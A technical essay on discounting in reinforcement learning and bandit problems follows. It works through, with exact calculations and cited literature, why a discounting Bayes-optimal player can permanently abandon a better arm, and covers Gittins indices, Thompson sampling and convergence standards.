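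A fallible opponent creates the same kind of competition, even when a draw counts as 0. Suppose one line of play wins on the fifth move with probability 0.6, another wins on the tenth move with probability 0.9, and both otherwise end in a draw. After discounting, the quick line is worth 0.30 and the slow line 0.22, so the agent chooses the quick line, even though it is less likely to win.

However, preferring short games isn't always a mistake. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers a series of games in which a new game starts as soon as the last one ends. The better player may then prefer a quick draw to a long win. If this player wins once every 40 moves on average, spending 60 moves on a single win means giving up one and a half wins in other games. An undiscounted agent that maximised its total reward over the series would make the same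 choice.

### Small weights and estimation errors

In practice, an agent's estimates of discounted value contain errors, and these turn a gradual discount into something close to a cut-off. Suppose the estimates can be wrong by as much as δ. A win n moves away is worth γ^n and a loss is worth −γ^n, so once γ^n falls below δ, the agent may mistake a loss for a win. The threshold is reached after ln(1/δ)/ln(1/γ) moves, which is again Leike's formula. With γ = 0.87 and errors of up to 0.01, the agent can't reliably tell a win from a loss 34 moves away.

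Experiments suggest that approximation makes low discount factors fail, although small weights may not be the whole explanation. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) used a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends, set so that moving left was always best, whatever the γ. An agent that stored a separate value for each state and action learned this at every γ they tried. When neighbouring states shared part of their estimates, as they must in large problems, performance dropped sharply below a certain γ. This threshold was higher when more states shared an estimate.

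Van Seijen and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 100 and saw no significant change, which suggests that the problem isn't simply that the values are too small to tell apart. They argue that a low γ makes the difference in value between the best action and the next best very uneven across states. In a chain with a single reward and no randomness, γ = 0.5 halves this difference with every step away from the reward. At the far end of a 50-state chain, it is more than 500 trillion times smaller than next to the reward, and one set of shared estimates has to fit both. When their agents learned values on a logarithmic scale, which evens out the differences, low discount factors worked much better.

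An agent can miss a distant reward for two different reasons. It may be unable to learn accurate values with a low γ, a problem that a better learning method can fix. In the delayed-payoff task, the agent already has accurate values and acts on them, so only a different discount would change what it does.

### When a shorter horizon does better

A high γ can also be the wrong choice. In another of van Seijen and colleagues' tasks, the agent has 12 steps to collect a large object and a small one. With a high γ, it goes for the large object first, which makes its route longer, and it runs out of time before collecting both. With a low γ, it starts with the small object and collects both. Across their examples, the best γ could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

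An inaccurate model of the environment is another reason to look less far ahead. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses work by Jiang and colleagues in which agents that planned with a model learned from limited data did best with a lower γ than the one used to evaluate them. A lower γ reduces the number of policies that could be optimal, so model errors have fewer ways to make a bad policy look good. The best γ for planning was intermediate, and it rose as the model became more accurate.

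The right horizon for an agent that is still learning may be short at first and longer later. A fixed γ can't provide this, and an agent that raises γ over time no longer has consistent plans. How much the agent learns also depends on what it tries, and a short horizon gives it less reason to try actions whose benefits come late.

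## A worked bandit in which the optimal player abandons the better arm

The two-armed bandit described earlier, in which the player tried the uncertain arm once, got nothing, and had to decide whether to try it again, is simple enough to solve exactly. To shorten the arithmetic, the familiar arm, A, now pays exactly 0.5 on every pull instead of 1 with probability 0.5. This makes no difference to a player who maximises expected reward. The uncertain arm, B, still pays 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the player initially considers the two cases equally likely.

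The solution below is calculated directly from these numbers and does not come from a published study, although the literature covers closely related problems. In *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009) study a safe arm and a risky arm that has three possible payoffs and is equally likely to be good or bad. They note that a closed formula for the quitting point already exists when the risky arm has only two possible payoffs, as B does.

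### Successes minus failures

The player's beliefs are easiest to follow as odds. Before the first pull, the odds that B is good are 1 to 1. A good arm is four times as likely as a bad one to produce a success, so by Bayes' rule each success multiplies the odds by 4. A bad arm is four times as likely as a good one to produce a failure, so each failure divides the odds by 4. A success and a failure therefore cancel out in either order, and the odds depend only on the count, which is the number of successes minus the number of failures. At a count of −2 the odds are 1 to 16, whether the player has seen 0 successes and 2 failures or 50 successes and 52 failures.

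Pulling A changes neither the count nor the weights a geometric player puts on future rewards, so a player who ever prefers A will keep choosing it from then on.

This argument doesn't work for every discount. *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) gives a condition under which a player who switches to a known arm never leaves it, and credits the result to Berry and Fristedt. If Γ_k is the weight that remains from step k onwards, the condition is

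Γ_(k+1)² ≥ Γ_k Γ_(k+2) at every step k.

A geometric discount satisfies it with equality. The quadratic discount, for which Γ_k = 1/k, violates it at every step.

B also becomes less attractive as the count falls. The optimal policy is therefore to pull B until the count reaches some number −m and then pull A forever. We now only need to find m.

### Finding the quitting point

A pull of B earns 0.3 more on average than a pull of A if B is good, and 0.3 less if B is bad. The value of a quitting point therefore depends on how long the player stays with B in each case, with later pulls discounted.

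Suppose B is good, and let T be the number of pulls until the count first drops by one. Let x be the expected value of γ^T, where γ^T counts as zero if the drop never happens. With probability 0.2 the next pull fails and T is 1. With probability 0.8 it succeeds, and the count then has to fall by two steps. Each of those steps takes an independent time with the same distribution as T, so together they contribute a factor of x². This gives

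x = 0.2γ + 0.8γx².

One solution of this equation is above 1 and so can't be an expected discount. The other is

x = (1 − √(1 − 0.64γ²)) / (1.6γ).

UC Davis' *First Passage of a One-Dimensional Random Walker* derives the general formula in the same way, for a walker who moves one place left or right at each step.

The corresponding number for a bad B is 4x, because any sequence of results that first lowers the count by one contains exactly one more failure than successes, and a bad arm is four times as likely as a good one to produce that sequence.

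To fall by m steps, the count must drop by one m times in a row. The expected discount when the player quits is therefore x^m for a good arm and (4x)^m for a bad one. The rest of the discount weight, 1 − x^m or 1 − (4x)^m, falls on pulls of B. Since the two cases are equally likely, the plan's normalised value is

0.5 + 0.15(1 − x^m) − 0.15(1 − (4x)^m) = 0.5 + 0.15[(4x)^m − x^m].

The best m is the one that makes the expression in square brackets largest. The table gives its value for three discount factors.

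| m | γ = 0.9 (x = 0.2125) | γ = 0.99 (x = 0.2459) | γ = 0.999 (x = 0.2496) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.738 | 0.749 |
| 2 | **0.677** | 0.907 | 0.934 |
| 3 | 0.605 | **0.937** | 0.979 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.932 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 0.443 | 0.919 | **0.991** |
| 6 | 0.377 | 0.905 | 0.990 |

The player should quit at −2 if γ is 0.9, at −3 if it is 0.99 and at −5 if it is 0.999. More generally, the best m is 1 for γ below about 0.862, 2 up to about 0.970, 3 up to about 0.993 and 4 up to about 0.998. After a single failure, another pull of B is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.862.

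A player who repeats the calculation later, at any other count, finds the same m, as time consistency requires.

### One losing run

Suppose that B succeeds on the first pull and then fails four times.

| Pulls of B so far | Last result | Count | Probability that B is good | Expected payoff of the next pull of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | success | 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
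| 2 | failure | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | failure | −1 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 4 | failure | −2 | 0.059 | 0.235 |
| 5 | failure | −3 | 0.015 | 0.209 |

A player with γ = 0.9 quits after the fourth pull, and a player with γ = 0.99 quits after the fifth. A player with γ = 0.999 is still pulling B at the end of the table.

The player with γ = 0.99 makes the fifth pull, even though its expected payoff is less than half of A's, because a good arm would be worth so much. If B is bad, staying with it until the count falls by one more step loses about 0.49 in discounted reward, because the count will probably fall soon. If B is good, the same plan gains about 22.6, because there is a three-in-four chance that the count will never fall that far. At a count of −2, the probability that B is good is 1/17, so the possible gain adds 1.33 to the plan's expected value and the possible loss subtracts 0.47. At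 −3, the probability is 1/65, so the gain adds only 0.35 while the loss subtracts 0.49, and the player quits.

Now suppose that B is good. A good arm produces these five results in this order with probability 0.13%, compared with 8.2% for a bad arm. From the sixth step on, the player earns 0.5 per step instead of an average of 0.8. A single success from B would raise the count to −2, and the player would resume pulling B. But the player no longer pulls B, so the estimate stays at 1/65 forever. The gap in reward therefore never closes, and the policy is not self-optimising.

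### How often the player abandons a good arm

The answer comes from the gambler's-ruin problem, in which a gambler wins or loses a dollar on each bet. *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (Sigman, 2009) proves that if the gambler wins each bet with probability p above one half and loses with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of ever falling b dollars below the starting point is (q/p)^b. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the chance that a good arm's count ever reaches −m is (0.2/0.8)^m = 4^(−m).

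| γ | Quits at | Chance of abandoning a good B | Estimate 1.2(1−γ) | Normalised value of the plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2 | 6.25% | 12% | 0.602 |
| 0.99 | −3 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.640 |
| 0.999 | −5 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.649 |

The same probability follows from comparing sequences of results. A bad arm is certain to reach −m eventually. Every sequence that ends there has m more failures than successes, so a good arm is 4^m times less likely to produce it. Since this factor is the same for every such sequence, a good arm that the player abandons has the same distribution of results before it is abandoned as a bad arm, so the player can't use those results to tell the two apart.

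Players who abandon a good arm therefore tend to do so early. On average they quit after 3.3 pulls if γ is 0.9, after 5 if it is 0.99 and after 8.3 if it is 0.999. A player still pulling a good arm after the first few dozen pulls is very unlikely to abandon it, because its count rises by an average of 0.6 per pull.

A player who knew from the start whether B was good would have an expected normalised value of 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the optimal plan averages less than 0.01 below this. About three-quarters of the shortfall comes from pulling a bad B, and about a quarter from abandoning a good one. But the few players who abandon a good B earn three-eighths less, on average, at every later step.

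With γ = 0.99, quitting at −4 instead of −3 reduces the chance of abandoning a good arm from 1.6% to 0.4% and lowers the normalised discounted value by only about 0.0007. The optimal player still quits at −3, because it maximises discounted value.

### The effect of a longer horizon

The estimate 1.2(1−γ) comes from asking when it pays to lower the quitting point by one more step. At a count of −m, the odds that B is good are 4^(−m). Staying with B until the count falls once more gains an amount proportional to 1 − x if B is good and loses an amount proportional to 1 − 4x if it is bad. The player should therefore continue as long as

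4^(−m) > (1 − 4x) / (1 − x).

A bad arm's count falls by 0.6 per pull on average, so it takes about 1.67 pulls to fall by one. When γ is close to 1, this makes 1 − 4x about 1.67(1−γ), while 1 − x is close to 3/4, the chance that a good arm's count never falls by one. The right-hand side is therefore about 2.2(1−γ), and the player quits at the first count where the odds are no higher than this.

Because the odds change by a factor of 4 at a time, the player usually overshoots the threshold. When γ is close to 1, the odds at the moment of quitting are between about 0.56(1−γ) and 2.2(1−γ). These odds equal the probability of abandoning a good arm, since both are 4^(−m). If m did not have to be a whole number, the best value of 4^(−m) would be ln(4x)/ln(x), which is about 1.67(1−γ)/ln 4, or 1.2(1−γ).

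The estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about two, as the table shows, but it gives the right trend. Since 1/(1−γ) measures the horizon, a player with a horizon ten times as long is roughly a tenth as likely to abandon a good arm.

The probability never reaches zero. For any γ below 1, 4x is below 1, so the value of the plan falls back towards 0.5 as m grows. Some finite m is therefore always best, and 4^(−m) is positive for every finite m. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, describe a risk of this kind as well known for bandits with independent arms whenever the player discounts the future.

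Quadrupling the horizon lowers the quitting point by only about one step, because one more failure already makes the odds four times worse. Rosenberg and colleagues obtain an upper limit on the quitting point in their three-payoff bandit by bounding how much reward an optimal player will give up to experiment. Their limit grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), much faster than the exact solution here. They didn't try to make it as tight as possible, and they call one step in their derivation very crude.

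### A seller who stops learning

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a similar problem in which a seller offers a price to one customer after another and sees only whether each one buys. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In their main example, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the steep curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the flat curve. At a price of 1 both probabilities are 0.5, so the seller learns nothing from the customer's decision. This price corresponds to arm A.

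Their seller is myopic in the bandit literature's sense, always charging the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. This price rises as the seller becomes more confident in the flat curve, and it equals 1 when the seller gives that curve a probability of two-thirds. A seller with exactly this belief charges 1 forever. Harrison and colleagues prove that a belief that starts on one side of two-thirds can never cross it, but may get closer and closer to it.

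They calculate the chance of getting stuck from the fact that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals the current one. Suppose the seller starts at one half. If the flat curve is correct, the belief must end at two-thirds. If the steep curve is correct, it ends at either zero or two-thirds. Let s be the chance that it ends at two-thirds when the steep curve is correct. Then

1/2 = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × s × 2/3,

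so s is one half. The same method confirms the result for the bandit. With γ = 0.9, a player's belief that B is good ends at 1/17 if B is bad. If B is good, it ends at 1/17 with some probability a and at 1 otherwise. The expected final belief is one half only if a is 1/16, or 6.25%.

The seller gets stuck much more often than the player abandons a good arm, but loses less each time. At a price of 1, the average revenue is 0.5 per customer, compared with about 0.54 at the best price for the steep curve and 0.53 at the best price for the flat one. Harrison and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of customers, with each curve correct in half of them. On average, the seller lost 14.5 customers' worth of ideal revenue over the first 250 customers and 27.4 over the first 500, so the loss kept growing at about 5% of ideal revenue.

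The two problems also differ in why learning stops. The seller doesn't discount and ignores the value of information. A bandit player who did the same, and tried B first, would quit at −1 and abandon a good arm 25% of the time. The optimal player with γ = 0.9 fully accounts for what each pull might reveal, which reduces that to 6.25%.

An earlier model by McLennan is a closer parallel to the optimal player. In it, a discounting seller chooses prices optimally over an infinite future. According to Harrison and colleagues, McLennan showed that the optimal seller's prices can still converge to the uninformative one for some pairs of demand curves. He did not find the optimal policy for general curves, a problem Harrison and colleagues describe as unsolved. The bandit can be solved exactly because the player has only two choices and every result changes the odds by the same factor.

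Harrison and colleagues also show that their seller can avoid the trap while losing little revenue. When they required the price to stay at least 0.2 away from 1, the average loss levelled off at about the ideal revenue from seven customers, even over 10,000 customers. This works because every price other than 1 is informative, including prices that earn nearly as much. But the bandit player can learn about B only by pulling it, and at a count of −3 each pull gives up 0.29 in expected reward.

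## How general the bandit failure is

The bandit above has one arm with a known payoff and one with only two possible types, but neither simplification causes the failure. Economists and statisticians have proved similar results for many uncertain arms and for much wider ranges of payoffs. The exceptions are mostly problems where the player keeps receiving information whatever they choose. A player who is willing to act at random can also avoid the failure.

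### A firm that settles on the wrong price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought the problem into economics. In his model, a firm that doesn't know how demand depends on price chooses from a finite set of prices to maximise discounted profit over an infinite future. Each price is an arm, because the firm learns how well a price sells only by charging it. Harrison and colleagues report Rothschild's conclusion that a firm following the optimal policy is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand. The firm may have a run of bad luck with the better price, switch to a worse one and stay there forever. Two firms with identical customers can therefore end up charging different prices.

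Hutter cites two textbooks for the same failure at every γ below 1, by Berry and Fristedt (1985) and by Kumar and Varaiya (1986).

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems, in which an agent controls a random process without knowing its parameters and discounts rewards over an infinite future. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. The optimal policy leads to complete learning in only some of these problems.

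Harrison and colleagues prove that their seller's beliefs converge under every pricing policy, including poor ones. This happens because a Bayesian's expected future belief equals the current one, and a probability with this property can't keep swinging by large amounts forever. The belief can still settle on a false value if the player's chosen action keeps producing the expected results, as arm A does.

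### The Gittins index

With several uncertain arms, the player must track a belief about each one. If each of five arms has 100 possible beliefs, there are 10 billion combinations, far too many to solve one by one. In 1974 Gittins and Jones showed that the player can evaluate each arm separately instead.

Consider a player who can pull a single arm or take a fixed payment λ per step, and who can switch to the payment at any time. The player takes the payment immediately if λ is high and tries the arm first if λ is low. The arm's Gittins index is the λ at which these two choices are equally good. *The Gittins Index* (2025) states the main theorem, that a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an arm with the highest index.

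For arm B in the worked bandit, the index has a simple formula. Let b be the probability that B is good, and let x be the number calculated earlier from γ. Then the index is

[0.8b(1 − x) + 0.2(1 − b)(1 − 4x)] / [b(1 − x) + (1 − b)(1 − 4x)].

This is B's average payoff per unit of discount weight if the player stays with B until the count of successes minus failures first falls one below its current value. A player who is now indifferent between B and the payment would prefer the payment after that drop, so that is the right time to stop.

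| Count | Expected payoff of the next pull | Index, γ = 0.9 | Index, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| −3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, so its index is 0.5. The player with γ = 0.9 therefore leaves B at −2 and the player with γ = 0.99 leaves it at −3, as before. B's index is higher than its expected reward because a pull also provides information, which is worth more to a patient player.

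Russo (2019) shows in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that, when payoffs are normally distributed, the difference between an arm's index and the γ-quantile of the player's belief about its mean payoff vanishes as the player becomes very patient (γ approaches 1). At γ = 0.99, the arm's mean has a 1% chance of exceeding this quantile. The player therefore judges each arm by an optimistic estimate, but for any given γ the degree of optimism never increases.

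An arm's index changes only when the player pulls that arm, so B's index stays at 0.35 after the player with γ = 0.9 leaves it. The player would return to B only if A were also uncertain and bad results lowered A's index below 0.35.

The theorem requires independent arms, geometric discounting and an infinite future. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) credits Berry and Fristedt with showing that the theorem fails in general for other discounts, and gives an example with only two pulls left. The player's belief about one arm's mean payoff has mean 0 and variance 1, and the belief about the other arm's has variance 1/2. An index rule adapted to the short horizon chooses the less uncertain arm once that arm's expected payoff exceeds about 0.08, but the optimal player chooses it only above about 0.12.

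### When the surviving arm is the worse one

In *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, Banks and Sundaram (1992) consider any number of independent arms, even infinitely many, with geometric discounting and a finite number of possible types for each arm. They use the index to prove that whenever an optimal player selects an arm, at least one of that arm's types gives it a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever.

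The idea is easiest to see when higher payoffs are always evidence of a better type. Suppose an arm could be one of several types and is in fact the best of them. If the player keeps pulling it, their belief concentrates on that type, and the arm's index rises towards that type's mean payoff, the highest value the index can take. High early payoffs can keep the index above those of the other arms in the meantime, since the other indices don't change while the player isn't pulling those arms.

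In this case, better types are also more likely to survive. Banks and Sundaram show that this may not be true when high payoffs can be evidence of a worse type.

When the player in the worked bandit first chooses B, B may survive forever because it is good, and the player is then right to keep it. A mistake is possible only if the surviving type yields less reward than some type of another arm that the player's results haven't ruled out. If the arms are independent, results from the surviving arm give no information about the other, so the probability that the first arm survives and the second is better is the product of two positive numbers.

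In the worked bandit, this condition holds once the player with γ = 0.99 has moved to A. A has only one type, so it is certain to survive, and there is still a 1 in 65 chance that B is good. If A gave 0.1 instead of 0.5, Banks and Sundaram's theorem would still apply, but the player would never have a reason to leave B, so they couldn't make this mistake.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, removed the restriction to finitely many types. Jacko (2019) writes in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that their theorem generalises both Banks and Sundaram's result and Rothschild's result for two arms with payoffs of 0 or 1. Bose, Magdalinos and Makris (2021), in *Learning with endogenous information*, summarise the theorem as showing that discounting leads to incomplete learning when the player's beliefs about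 an arm change only when the player pulls it.

A continuous range of types doesn't help, as a calculation shows. Suppose that B's probability of paying 1 has a uniform prior on [0, 1] and that γ = 0.99. The player starts with B, because it has the same expected payoff as A and pulling it also provides information.

After four failures in a row, the expected payoff of B's next pull is 1/6, so pulling B would reduce the normalised value by 0.01 × (1/2 − 1/6), or about 0.0033. Even if that pull revealed B's exact probability, the expected gain would be only about 0.0026, which is less than the loss, so the player must have quit B by this point. The chance that B is better than A and still starts with four failures is 0.6%, so at least 0.6% of players abandon a better arm.

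The same argument works for every γ below 1, because a long enough losing run makes the possible gain from another pull smaller than the expected loss. A good arm can produce such a run unless its payoffs are certain.

### No deterministic policy is certain to succeed

In the worked bandit, no deterministic policy (one that never chooses its actions at random) is self-optimising with probability one under geometric discounting. This includes deterministic policies that put less weight on discounted reward and keep testing B for longer. The proof is by contradiction.

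First suppose that B is bad. Each pull of B has an expected reward of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and no later step can make up the difference. That step carries 1 − γ of the remaining discount weight, so the player's normalised value is at least 0.3(1 − γ) below the best possible. If the gap is to converge to zero, then with probability one the policy must pull a bad B only finitely often.

The player then has a finite record of results from B and pulls A forever. There are only countably many finite records, and the probabilities of stopping after each one add up to one, so the player stops after at least one of them with positive probability. If that record contains s successes and f failures, a bad B produces it with probability 0.2^s × 0.8^f.

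Now suppose B is good. It produces the same record with probability 0.8^s × 0.2^f, which is also positive. Since A always pays exactly 0.5 and the policy doesn't randomise, the player sees the same history as before and again pulls A forever. The gap is 0.3 at every later step, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof shows only that the probability of failure is above zero, and a player can make it very small. A player who quits at a count of −10 abandons a good B about one time in a million. With γ = 0.99, this policy lowers the normalised value at the start from 0.640 to 0.627.

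The argument depends on the fixed horizon, which ensures that the agent gives up at least 0.3(1 − γ) in discounted reward with each test. Under the quadratic discount, the next reward's share of the remaining weight shrinks as the agent ages, so the loss from a single test falls towards zero. The argument therefore doesn't contradict Hutter's positive theorem about age-based discounts.

### Thompson sampling

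Randomised policies escape the proof, because two players with the same record may act differently. Thompson proposed one of the best known for bandits in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to the general setting, in which what happens next may depend on the whole history. Their agent repeats these steps:

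1. Draw one environment at random, giving each candidate its current posterior probability.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior with everything observed, and draw again.

The effective horizon here is the one for a fraction ε of the discount weight, and the agent lowers ε towards zero over time.

In the worked bandit, the Bayes-optimal player with γ = 0.99 gives up on B at a count of −3. At the same count, a player using Thompson sampling has a 1 in 65 chance of drawing the good B at the start of each round, and if that happens, the player pulls B for the whole round. This eventually happens with probability one, and if B is good, its count will then probably rise.

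Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's normalised value and the best possible value converges to zero, whichever environment is true. They assume a countable class of environments that contains the true one, finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1. The discount weights need only be non-negative and have a finite sum. Geometric weights meet these conditions for every γ below 1, so the theorem doesn't require a growing horizon.

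In his thesis, Leike explains the result intuitively by sorting the candidate environments into three groups. Some are close enough to the truth that their best policies do well in it. Others are too optimistic, and an agent that acts on one of them soon gets lower rewards than predicted. The dangerous ones are too pessimistic, such as a candidate in which B is bad when B is actually good, because an agent that acts on one of them never tests it. But the agent sometimes draws a candidate from the first group, and then the rewards are higher than the pessimistic candidates predict.

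### Different senses of convergence

Leike and colleagues' theorem concerns convergence in mean, which allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes as long as their probability falls to zero. The impossibility proof concerns almost sure convergence, which requires that, with probability one, the gap shrinks to zero along the agent's actual history.

Thompson sampling with one draw per horizon doesn't converge almost surely in the worked bandit. When B is bad, the probability of drawing a good B keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the player always draws one again eventually. The player then spends nearly the whole horizon on the wrong arm, and the gap jumps to almost 0.3. Leike and colleagues prove the same negative result with a different example, also under geometric discounting.

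The Bayes-optimal policy fails even in mean because, when B is good, the expected gap settles at 0.3 times the probability that the player abandons B. This gap is about 0.019 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

In this bandit, a player that draws a new environment at every step converges almost surely. If B is bad, the expected gap is at most 0.3 times the current probability that B is good, and vice versa. While the player remains unsure, it keeps drawing B and gaining evidence, so the probability of the wrong type converges to zero almost surely, and so does the gap. Leike and colleagues expected redrawing at every step to have this effect, given strong assumptions about the discount. For general environments, they left open whether any randomised policy can achieve almost sure convergence.

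The escape depends partly on when the value is measured. Just before a random draw, the expected loss from a small chance of pulling B is very small. Once the draw has selected B, the player still loses 0.3 on that pull if B is bad.

A weaker standard, which requires only that the average gap over time converge to zero, allows occasional tests. Suppose the player tests B at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise pulls whichever arm looks better. This policy is deterministic, so the proof above applies to it, and a bad B produces a gap of at least 0.3(1 − γ) at every test. But the player loses only about 6 in total reward to these tests over the first million steps, while a player who pulls A for all of those steps when B is good loses 300,000. The average gap converges to zero and the player finds the better arm with probability one, so failing the almost sure standard is not always serious.

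Jacko traces the different standards to different schools of research. Researchers who follow Robbins prioritize finding the better arm over the reward earned along the way. Those who follow Berry or Gittins trade the two off, using a finite horizon or a discount factor to set the weights.

A policy can also find good arms eventually and still perform poorly for a long time. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) discusses a player who stays with the first arm until it fails once, with the second until it fails twice in a row, and so on. If the arms' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this player's long-run success rate is 100%, but the rate over the first 500 pulls is only 79%. Other strategies with the same long-run rate reach 92% over those 500 pulls.

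### What Thompson sampling costs

Committing to each draw for a whole horizon can waste many steps in a bandit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a round lasts 459 steps, so a player at a count of −3 waits almost 30,000 steps on average before testing B again, compared with 65 for a player who redraws at every step. Longer rounds make more sense in environments where a plan takes many steps to show results.

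*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) compares the two schedules in simulations of an online retailer that bids for advertising and sets discounts on bundles. In two weak markets, an agent that drew a new model every period earned 91 and 161 less revenue over 500 seasons than the best policy for the true market. An agent that drew one model per season earned 681 and 713 less. The difference arose in the first seasons, when agents sometimes drew a model of a strong market and offered discounts that didn't pay off. The agent that drew every period could react in the next period, while the other had to wait until the next season.

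Thompson sampling also needs the true environment to be among the candidates. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study a bandit in which the player considers two models, both of which may be wrong. The player's beliefs can either settle on one model or keep moving between the two forever, in which case the player never stops experimenting.

Even where the theorem applies, following it may be dangerous. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps, situations from which it can't recover. Once it is caught, every action is equally bad, so anything it does counts as optimal by this standard. It must even explore all the traps, in case there is a reward in one of them. Bandits have no such traps, because every arm remains available after a mistake.

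### When every pull is informative

The bandit failure requires an arm that tells the player nothing about the alternatives. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, remove this feature by letting every arm depend on one common unknown number Z. The payoff of arm i is

η_i + u_i Z + noise,

where the player knows η_i and u_i. For example, one arm might pay Z on average and another −Z. A player who pulls only the first arm then learns just as much about the second.

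If no u_i is zero, the player can estimate Z from each payoff by subtracting η_i and dividing by u_i. The average of these estimates converges to Z whichever arms the player chooses, provided that Z and the noise have finite variance. The player therefore learns Z under every policy, including the greedy policy of considering only the next payoff.

Mersereau and colleagues also prove that the optimal discounted policy eventually agrees with the greedy one. The greedy choice is optimal whenever the highest expected payoff exceeds the second highest by more than γ/(1 − γ) times the largest |u_i| times the standard deviation of the player's belief about Z. This standard deviation shrinks to zero, while the two best arms have different payoffs with probability one because Z has a continuous distribution and no two u_i are equal. The condition therefore eventually holds, and both policies settle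 on the best arm.

This exception can fail if u_i is zero for just one arm, because that arm's payoff carries no information about Z. The arm then plays the same role as A in the worked bandit. Mersereau and colleagues show that with normal distributions, both the greedy and the optimal player can settle on this arm when it isn't the best, as long as it looks best for some estimate of Z.

They contrast their result with ordinary bandits, for which they say no policy is guaranteed to find the best arm. This claim is too strong, and the player who tests B at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 is a counterexample. The incomplete-learning theorems concern the policy that maximises discounted reward, not every policy.

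Bose and colleagues find complete learning in a problem where data arrive whatever the decision maker does. In their main example, a firm regularly has the chance to adopt a new technology and sees whether it would be profitable before deciding. Past decisions affect how often profitable opportunities arise, but the firm doesn't know how strongly. Each new opportunity can provide evidence about this effect, even if the firm turns it down. Their conditions ensure that the firm starts experimenting again after a period of little experimentation. Under these conditions, its beliefs converge to the truth at an exponential rate.

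A changing environment can also bring a player back to B. If B sometimes switched between good and bad, with the same probability in each direction, then after a player left B, their estimate of the probability that it was good would drift back towards one half. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) studies beliefs that drift towards a fixed point in this way, and proves that an optimal learner can stop for good only if acquiring information isn't worthwhile at that point. In some cases, learners whose starting beliefs fall within a certain range never acquire information, while others go through repeated cycles of learning and forgetting.

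### Traps with a continuous choice

Unlike a bandit player, a seller who can set any price can experiment cheaply by moving slightly away from the uninformative price, but such a small change also provides little information. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) gives general conditions under which learning can still stop before reaching the truth.

The agent doesn't know which of finitely many parameters is true and chooses from a continuous range of actions. One action is uninformative because its results have the same distribution under every parameter. A belief is critical if an agent holding it would choose this action. Near a critical belief, the agent's actions are almost uninformative, so its beliefs change only slightly at each step.

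Suppose each result either halves the distance to the critical belief or increases it by half, with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so over many steps the distance almost always shrinks towards zero. Loertscher and McLennan call this a ratchet effect. It occurs when the expected logarithm of the distance falls at each step, whichever direction the belief approaches from. An agent that starts close enough to the critical belief then has a high probability of converging to it and never learning the truth. If the expected logarithm rises, the probability of converging is zero.

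They first prove this for agents that ignore the future, then show that such traps persist when γ is positive but small enough. Their result applies less to patient agents, because when γ is close to 1, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake, and the optimal policy jumps from one side of that action to the other. The worked bandit has no comparable safe range, since its player can abandon a good arm at any γ below 1.

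The simulated retailer in *Learning to bid and bundle* can get stuck bidding zero, the lowest bid available. In reality the market is strong and clicks are cheap, but the retailer starts out 98% confident that useful bids are higher than it can afford. An agent that acts on the average of its models bids zero in every situation, so it never gets the paid clicks that could correct this belief.

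## Is giving up a mistake? Discounting as a preference and as a device

In the worked bandit, the optimal player with γ = 0.9 leaves arm B for good once failures outnumber successes by two, when the probability that B is good has fallen to 1/17. Both sides of the dispute accept this calculation but disagree about what γ stands for. If γ expresses how much the player values later rewards, leaving is correct, because further tests would be expected to lose more discounted reward than they gain. But a designer who wants good results in the long run may have used γ only to keep the sum of rewards finite. If B is in fact good, that designer permanently loses reward when the player leaves it.

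### What further tests would cost

If there are 3,200 such players and half of them have a good B, all 1,600 with a bad B eventually leave it, and so do 100 with a good one. One in 17 of the players who leave is therefore leaving a good arm. That is exactly the probability they assign to B being good, so they aren't overconfident.

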